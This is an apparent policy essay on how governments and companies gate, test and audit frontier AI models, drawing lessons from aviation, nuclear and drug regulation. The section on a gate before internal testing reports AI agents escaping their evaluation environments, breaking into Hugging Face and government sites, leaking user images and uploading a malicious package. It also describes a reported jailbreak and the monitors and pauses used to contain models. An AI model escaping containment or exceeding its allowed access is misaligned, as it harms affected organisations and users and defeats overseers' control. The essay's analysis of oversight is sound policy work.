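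The department's letter gave no details of the danger. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the decision to an Amazon researcher's report of a jailbreak in Fable 5, which Amazon's chief executive passed to officials. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the report, replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

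On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which the company said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to The Free Press Journal. A persistent attacker might still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to detect repeated attempts.

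Officials and journalists disagree about how much technical evidence mattered. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing body, which was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter, S&P Global (2026) reports. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over.

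On 25 June, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI started with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

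OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), but Tom's Hardware reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model without approval. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. The consumer technology site Automated Home dates the general release to 9 July, after a 12-day preview.

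| | Criterion written beforehand | Evidence | Competent reader | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 and the framework | Planned, but classified | Up to 30 days of government access | The NSA and other agencies | None under the order |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None made public | A reported jailbreak and some government tests | The US centre, apparently with little influence | Yes, through export law |
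| Delay of GPT-5.6 | None made public | OpenAI's account of the model, then the preview | Not clear | An official request, backed by a reported warning |

The government thus had a criterion it could not enforce, and it had published no criterion for using the power it did have. Kessler came close to linking the two in July, when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", though the order signed that same month had disclaimed any approval requirement.

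Export law is an awkward basis for a stage gate. Reddie points out that it was written for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, while a model like Fable stays on American servers and foreigners use it remotely. Export law can stop a foreigner from using a dangerous model, but it does not by itself stop an American criminal from doing so. Anthropic, which had the most reason to resent the intervention, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

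### A gate before internal testing

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models had escaped the environment meant to contain them and reached the open internet. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the break-in as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

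OpenAI soon admitted that its agents had also breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the incidents came largely from internal evaluations rather than customer use. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

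A gate at release comes too late to prevent this. Order 14409 gives the government 30 days of access shortly before a developer shares a model with its partners, and the export controls on Fable took effect after the launch. By then the company has been running the model for some time, with tools and sometimes a route to the internet. Nuclear regulators place a gate before fuel loading, and the FDA places one before the first human dose. For an AI model, the corresponding point is before it first runs code or uses tools in training or testing, and the criterion should be whether the company can contain it.

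OpenAI now runs some of its own checks at this point. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring. Automated monitors now look for problems such as data theft or unauthorised access. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

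In September an agent got through a gap in the new internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models. By November it had decided to train frontier models without live internet access, and it had its strongest models continually trying to break out so that staff could find the weaknesses first.

Criteria for a model that does not yet exist are difficult to write because developers cannot forecast its abilities as reliably as reactor operators forecast a chain reaction. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by training in smaller steps and testing after each. OpenAI did this in August, when it held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence from smaller runs about the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring structured safety documentation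 before any such run continues. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries, but acknowledges that they do not yet meet that standard.

Commitments to governments have only begun to reach this early stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which adopts definitions from Californian and European law, covers models that the company has released to outsiders, but it covers internal models only in some cases. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. The controls are meant to keep models from gaining unexpected access to other computer systems. Mediafax's *Casa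 Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing Reuters, reports that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for the controls. Each company will write its own standards and hire its own auditor.

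## Relying on company engineers and outside assessors

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it lets the manufacturer's own employees decide on its behalf whether much of the design meets the rules. This gives companies a larger role than letting them hire their own auditors. The practice has a long safety record, but it failed to stop the flight-control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

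### How the FAA delegates

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which safety rules apply to a new aircraft. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which explain how it will prove that each part complies, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The FAA keeps some plans for its own engineers and delegates the rest. For a delegated plan, company engineers run the tests and write the reports. Another company employee, acting for the FAA, then decides whether the reports prove compliance. The FAA oversees the employees who act for it and issues the final certificate.

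The agency used to appoint such employees one by one, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under rules it adopted in 2005, it began to authorise whole companies instead. Boeing received this authority in 2009 and from then on chose and managed the employees itself. By the time of the crashes, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees working under this authority.

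The FAA delegates mainly because it could not hire enough engineers to do the work itself. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that bringing the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency's whole certification service had about 1,300 people at the time. Company engineers also know the aircraft best, and few people outside the industry have ever designed one.

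Elwell could also point to a decade in which American airlines made more than 90 million flights with one passenger death. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, but a system that routinely approved bad designs could hardly have produced that record.

### How the 737 MAX software got through

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

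Boeing staff worried that regulators would demand more certification work and pilot training if they saw MCAS as a new function. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, the staff decided in 2013 to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee with delegated authority agreed.

Boeing then rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds. Under American rules, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure may happen no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. The major rating allowed the software to rely on one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

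Boeing had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly if MCAS activated in error. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House report found that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of this and none told the agency. In 2015 another such employee asked whether one faulty sensor could cause MCAS to malfunction, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

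In early 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the software could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. It also removed a safeguard that had required a second measurement, of the aircraft's acceleration, before the software acted. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. The training officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them, though a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

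Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the work. It had at first kept 59 of the project's 87 certification plans. By November 2016, according to the inspector general, it kept 12 of 91 and had delegated the rest. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond. In December, its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people.

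### The inquiries and the 2020 law

A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that heavy delegation does not in itself make an aircraft unsafe. But it found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary also defended the delegation system in January 2020, while recommending improvements.

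The House report, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, was much harsher, blaming Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy and calling the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded reported undue pressure. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on other matters, including how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

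These findings are compatible because delegating routine work freed the FAA's engineers for harder problems but did not help them find those problems. The FAA was examining 12 of the 91 plans itself, or 13 percent. That could have been enough if the 12 had included the most dangerous ones, but the agency had to understand the design to choose well, and it was relying on Boeing's account of what was new.

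Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It dealt with several of these weaknesses:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom an airliner manufacturer selects for delegated work, and must assign its own specialists to advise them.
- Managers at the manufacturer may not interfere with that work.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
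- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

The last rule is the one that would have mattered most for MCAS, because it requires officials to examine the four-second assumption themselves.

The law left the employees on Boeing's payroll. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, particularly in decisions about salary and layoffs. The FAA can also take back work it has delegated. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that clear individual new MAX aircraft to fly, and issued them itself. It did not let Boeing resume until September 2025, and then only in alternate weeks.

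### Dividing the work between public and private bodies

AI regulators have to decide which checks they could safely leave to others. To help answer this, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues examined nine existing oversight systems in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). Besides aircraft certification, they studied medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each system, they asked who devised the checks, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

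Their test has three steps. The first is to decide how critical the check is. A check is critical if the possible harm is great or poorly understood, if the company's claims are hard to verify, or if the assessor must see sensitive information. A critical check needs an independent assessor, meaning a public body or one that a public body appoints. A company should choose its own assessor only where the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standard.

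The second step is to ask who has the staff, skill and access, or could acquire them efficiently. A public body may manage a few very demanding examinations a year, but it can't test every new radio. The third step is to give the job to whoever has the right combination of independence and capacity.

By this test, the state should handle the most dangerous AI testing. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in testing for national security threats, especially when the tests need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could run standard benchmarks and audit a company's management and most of its security.

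The evidence behind this is suggestive at best. Across the nine cases, governments did more of the checking where the risks were more critical and a few companies dominated the market. But the study did not measure whether any of the systems worked, so what governments tend to do may not be what they should do. Some of its measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. It placed aviation among the industries with heavy public involvement, which is accurate for the FAA's formal role but shows little about who judged the evidence on the MAX.

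Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of auditing staff. They took staff numbers from the American regulators in their sample and scaled them to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue. They call this a rough first estimate and acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits. If sales doubled, the staffing estimate would double too, even if the same few companies released the same number of models.

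They also assume that some tests would need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. If five developers were each tested for four kinds of threat, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, running all the tests at once would require up to 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 auditors.

### Who pays, who picks and who can act

The American steamboat inspectors of 1838 collected their fees from the owners they inspected. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and chose them too. These auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. In an experiment that Stein and colleagues cite, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) had a randomly chosen group of plants use auditors whom the researchers assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and checked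 with surprise repeat measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also far easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so leniency would be harder to detect in an AI assessor.

#### Licensed verification organisations

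The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require large AI developers to hire an "independent verification organization". The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would license these private firms and receive their reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. Transformer notes that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations under the draft.

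In July, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which applies this duty to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The developer hires the verifier and must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't soften the report first. The developer has 14 days to respond, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate.

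If the verifier finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. Before that point, the government can demand new assessments and fine a company that withholds information, but the bill does not clearly require the company to fix the problems the verifier finds. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has advocated for licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix such problems earlier.

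To keep verifiers honest, the bill requires the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it assessed turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This incentive is sensible, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence and clients for years before anything exposed it. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the department would be almost the only body able to punish careless work.

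The standard is also difficult to apply. Protection is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but deciding how much medical research would justify a small chance of mass death is a political judgement. Under the bill, the verifier is the first to make that judgement.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

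#### Ball's private governance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), proposes making the arrangement voluntary. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could choose to submit to one of them. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

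Ball thinks that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which approach to AI oversight works best. Competing bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would also compete on price, which gives them a reason to ask less of their customers. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but somebody in government would have to recognise that one had begun. A developer that expected to fail could also stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits.

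California has since adopted something similar. Two laws signed in September 2026 create a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers and, from 2029, a compulsory register of AI auditors, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest likely to impair their objectivity. No company has to undergo an audit, though an audit can reduce its legal liability. Illinois legislators have gone further by passing the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models, Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports. The federal bill would override such state rules.

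#### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Defense Department appoint research centres as assessors under Order 14409, the voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

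This removes the steamboat problem but creates a milder one. The centres would be checking standards set by the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that funds them. They would probably be quicker to find fault with a developer than with their sponsor.

#### Voluntary evaluators

Most outside testing today happens because a company agrees to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. This is overstated, since British and American government bodies also test models, but their tests also depend largely on the companies' consent.

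METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This shows that even an independent evaluator may be unable to afford a large investigation without help from the company under investigation, though it doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

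The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | Who sees the findings | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The developer | The developer, among licensed firms | The Commerce Department and the developer; the public gets a redacted copy | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Ball's private bodies | The developer, as their customer | The developer, among authorised bodies | The private body | The private body, by refusing to certify |
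| Research centres | The government | The Defense Department | The federal agencies | The agencies, though Order 14409 lets them block nothing |
| Voluntary evaluators | Donors or the developer, sometimes in free computing | The developer | The developer and anyone it agrees to tell | The developer |

The research centres are the only assessors that developers neither pay nor choose, but only the licensed verifiers have a power to stop a model. A government could give independent assessors that power. It could charge developers a fee, as Congress did with steamboat owners in 1852, and assign the assessors itself.

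### The skill a state has to keep

Supporters of private verifiers argue that these verifiers will reduce the expertise the government needs. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026) calls private organisations inherently more agile than a federal regulator. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress should not simply pay the US centre to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet.

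That premise is largely right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also describes AI assessment as an open technical problem and says that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to. But Stein and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from it, and their argument is stronger. An official can check whether an assessor followed a standard test, but while assessors are still inventing their tests, the official has to judge whether the tests themselves work. Competition among firms may well produce better tests, but someone without a stake in the result must be able to tell which ones are better.

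Choosing assessors therefore takes scientific skill. Before licensing a verifier, the Commerce Department would have to find that every element of the verifier's plan, including its benchmarks and methods, was adequate. The June draft would have given the US centre $100 million a year and let it pay specialists above the normal federal scale. A critical essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the July bill dropped both provisions and gave the work to a new official with no dedicated budget. Such an office would have little choice but to approve plans that looked professional.

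To check assessors, a regulator has to repeat some of their work. The Gujarat researchers could measure the auditors' honesty only because they sent their own teams back to the same chimneys. An AI regulator would need its own access to the models, its own computing budget and test questions that neither the developer nor the assessor had seen. It should repeat some tests, chosen at random, and always examine whatever is new. MCAS is a good reason for the regulator's own engineers to decide what counts as new.

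To overrule an assessor, officials need the authority to reject its finding and enough knowledge to defend that decision against a company's best engineers. They also need managers who will back them, which the FAA's specialists did not always have. And they must be able to do some of the assessor's work themselves if they withdraw its licence, because a regulator will be very reluctant to dismiss the only firm that can test a model.

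Delegation can still save a great deal of labour. If private verifiers did the work of the 240 auditors in the earlier example and the government repeated one test in ten, the repeats would occupy about 24 people. But 24 hacking experts could not check a finding about biological weapons. A full team of 12 for each of the four threats would take 48 people, plus those who license the verifiers and enforce the rules. Private assessors can reduce the number of specialists a state needs in each field, but the state still needs some in every field where it may have to refuse approval.

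## Keeping the overseer independent and staffed

Government specialists can refuse approval only if their superiors will support them, and only while enough specialists remain to do the work. That support is uncertain in an agency that also promotes the technology it oversees. Its leaders have to show that the industry is growing, so a safety finding that delays a plant makes them look unsuccessful at half their job. Even if they sincerely believe the technology is safe, they have a reason to postpone an expensive test or interpret an ambiguous result generously.

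### The Atomic Energy Commission and the split of 1974

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It expected the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made the country's nuclear weapons, both to encourage the new industry and to license its plants. Some people soon suggested giving these two jobs to separate agencies, but the idea seemed premature, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of nuclear regulation. Nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors. The AEC gave its regulators their own director in 1961 and moved them to separate offices in 1963, but the same five commissioners still headed both sides.

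The arrangement came under strain in the late 1960s, when utilities ordered much larger reactors. Engineers had trusted the containment building around a small reactor to hold even a melted core. They could not be sure that a large reactor's building would do the same, so safety depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. The AEC planned to study such accidents in a special test reactor in Idaho. But it diverted money from that project to the fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, over the objections of its regulatory staff. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, called the breeder "a priority national goal".

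Preliminary experiments in late 1970 and early 1971 went badly. Researchers heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape and injected emergency water. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The results cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict what would happen in such an accident. They did not prove that working plants were unsafe, because real cores were 12 feet long and differed from the model in other ways.

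The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them even from the congressional committee that supervised it. Utilities were pressing for faster licensing, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to back the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC published interim rules for emergency cooling before its task force had finished studying the problem. The news came out anyway. Public hearings on the rules lasted 135 days, exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts and led to small but important changes.

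Concern for the industry also affected decisions that had little to do with reactor accidents. When critics wanted limits on the hot water that plants discharged into rivers, the AEC replied that it had no legal power to set them. It then opposed bills that would have given it that power without placing the same limits on fossil-fuel plants. In 1970 it announced plans to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine before it had thoroughly studied the geology. The plan collapsed two years later, after critics' doubts about the site proved correct. According to the NRC's history, these disputes obscured the many requirements that the AEC's regulators had imposed against the industry's wishes.

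The regulators also had far less money than the developers. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill to split the agency, called the regulatory side "weak and undernourished". In the 1969 budget year, the AEC had $9 million for regulating civilian reactors and $230 million for developing them. By 1974 the regulators' budget had grown to $54 million, but the developers had $332 million.

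The split had motives besides safety. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. The proposal therefore attracted both people who thought the AEC was too lenient and people who thought it was too slow. According to *Atomic Fission*, the official history of the split (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies began work on 19 January 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development, weapons and the national laboratories. The NRC took over licensing, inspection and the security of commercial nuclear materials.

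The NRC also acquired its own research staff. The original bill would have made it rely on the development agency's researchers or on outside contractors. The Senate Committee on Government Operations objected that this would leave the separation incomplete. It wanted most of the AEC's 54 managers of reactor safety research to move to the regulator, with full access to the laboratories they left. Budget officials expected the regulators' operating budget to rise from $54 million to $125 million in a year, with research accounting for $53 million of the $71 million increase.

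After the split, developers could no longer overrule the regulators on safety, but the regulators could still focus on the wrong dangers. In 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling system, which had caused so much argument, started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced its flow to a trickle.

### India's regulator

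In 1983 India set up a separate nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, but placed it under the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the department that built and ran the reactors. A. Gopalakrishnan, who chaired the board from 1993 to 1996, later wrote that about 95 percent of its evaluation committee members were on that department's payroll. Reviewers who questioned a design might therefore have been questioning their own employer's work.

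In a 2012 review, India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found that the board was legally subordinate to the government, could not make its own rules and had no say over penalties. The maximum fine for some offences was 500 rupees, then about $9. The board had never written the national radiation safety policy that its founding order called for in 1983. No Indian nuclear power plant had a decommissioning plan, not even those that had run for 30 years.

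The auditor also found that only 5,270 of the country's 57,443 medical X-ray facilities had registered with the board, and that the board had missed about 85 percent of the inspections due at radiotherapy and industrial radiography sites. Most of these sites had nothing to do with the atomic energy department, so the board's position under the commission cannot directly explain why it neglected them. A shortage of staff and legal powers is a more likely cause, and a fully independent board with the same budget might have missed just as many inspections.

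In 2011 India's government introduced a bill to create a new, statutory regulator, but it lapsed in 2014. An IAEA review team recommended in 2015 that India put the board's independence into law. In December 2025 Parliament gave the board a statutory basis through an act that also opened nuclear power to private companies. But the act lets the Atomic Energy Commission set up the committee that proposes the board's members, so the commission still influences who regulates its reactors.

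### Who pays the reviewers

A regulator with full legal independence still needs money for salaries. In the United States, drug approvals had fallen behind by the early 1990s because the FDA lacked staff. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications and spend the money on reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to aim for a decision within 12 months on most applications and within 6 on urgent ones. According to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, the listed application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, and the programme increased the speed of review by 50 percent.

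Critics feared that companies were buying leniency. Carpenter, Chernew, Smith et al. (2003) tested whether the source of the FDA's funding affected review speed. They related the approval times of 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 to the number of FDA staff and the characteristics of each company. Reviews took 3.3 months less for every 100 additional staff, and they found no further effect of the 1992 user-fee law. HealthDay's *Drug Company Fees to FDA Don't Buy Special Treatment* adds that staff numbers had been rising for about five years before the law took effect. Had staffing stayed at its 1980 level, the average approval would still have taken about 24 months, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA 'has no impact on approval times'* (2003).

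The fees mattered because they paid for many of the later reviewers, but the study suggests that the same amount of tax money would have worked as well. Its estimate applies only within the range of staffing that the FDA actually had. Extrapolating further would give impossible results, such as 800 extra staff reducing a 24-month review to less than zero months. Staffing and review speed both rose over the period, so other gradual improvements at the agency may explain part of the effect.

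That study did not examine whether faster reviews were worse, but a 2008 study by Carpenter and two colleagues examined the deadlines that came with the fees. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were 5.5 times more likely than other drugs to be withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times more likely to receive the strongest safety warnings, as Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008) reports. These estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn, and FDA officials disputed some of the data, but rushed decisions are a plausible cause. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter urges Congress to pay for more reviewers and to judge the FDA on the quality of its reviews as well as their speed.

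### How an overseer is captured

User fees are only one way a company might influence its regulator. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, distinguishes capture through material rewards, shared culture and control of information. A safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the others.

The most familiar material reward is a well-paid job, and an official who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office, but also studies that found companies often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, presumably because they knew the rules well. A cooling-off period, which bars officials from joining the industry for a year or two after they leave, makes it harder to trade a decision for a job,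 but it also makes the government a less attractive employer. For a specialist whose only other likely employers are the companies the agency regulates, a two-year ban could mean two years without suitable work.

People can also move from industry into oversight. The first international chemical weapons inspectors included many former chemical plant workers, and steamboat engineers became boiler inspectors. Governments can also borrow experts through secondments, in which someone works for another organisation for a limited time. Canada plans to second 50 leaders from technology, finance and other fields into its public service. An agency can limit conflicts of interest by keeping such people away from decisions about their former employers, although those may be the decisions they know most about. If they leave before teaching anyone else, the agency will soon need to borrow experts again.

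Cultural capture can happen without any reward. Officials who share a profession and a workplace with company engineers may come to see problems as those engineers do, and this is difficult to detect from outside. For example, large drug companies used to get faster approvals than small ones, which looks like favouritism. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs and attributed the difference mainly to reviewers' familiarity with companies that had applied often and their preference for the first drugs for a disease. Familiarity can legitimately save time, because a reviewer who knows how a company runs its trials has less to learn. But it might also lead reviewers to trust a company too much, and approval times alone cannot distinguish the two.

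The usual safeguard is to rotate inspectors. The NRC normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. Rotation removes someone who knows that plant's pumps, people and old faults, and the inspector may then have to train on another make of reactor.

Companies that control information can mislead even an honest and sceptical official. They may send only part of it, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX's flight-control software, or send so much that nobody can read it all. The best safeguard is the ability to run independent tests, which is why the Senate committee wanted the nuclear regulator to have its own researchers. It is also the most expensive, since the state pays to repeat work the company has already done. Publishing the reasons for decisions costs less. Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they received on each proposed rule and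 explain why they accepted or rejected each one. This helps outsiders notice if a regulator always accepts one company's arguments, but it cannot reveal evidence the company withheld.

All of these safeguards take staff time. Von Knebel concludes that understaffed regulators depend more on the companies they oversee, so a government can make capture more likely by letting its experts leave.

### The US nuclear regulator since 2025

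President Trump's *Executive Order 14300* (23 May 2025) directed the NRC to reorganise, reduce its staff and rewrite its regulations, though it allowed some functions to grow, including licensing new reactors. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide whether existing ones could keep running. The NRC charges companies for its reviews, and the order enforces the deadlines by limiting those charges, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

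#### The government's case

The order blames the NRC for much of the decline in reactor construction. Companies completed 133 civilian reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order argues that the NRC guards against remote risks without considering the drawbacks of having less nuclear power, and that its hourly charges reward slow work.

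The complaint about delay has some basis. The NRC took nearly four years to license those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. But regulation was only one cause of the decline. Electricity demand also slowed and construction costs rose in the 1970s. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that defends the changes, notes that the NRC expanded to about 4,000 employees by 2010 to handle an expected wave of applications, most of which came to nothing.

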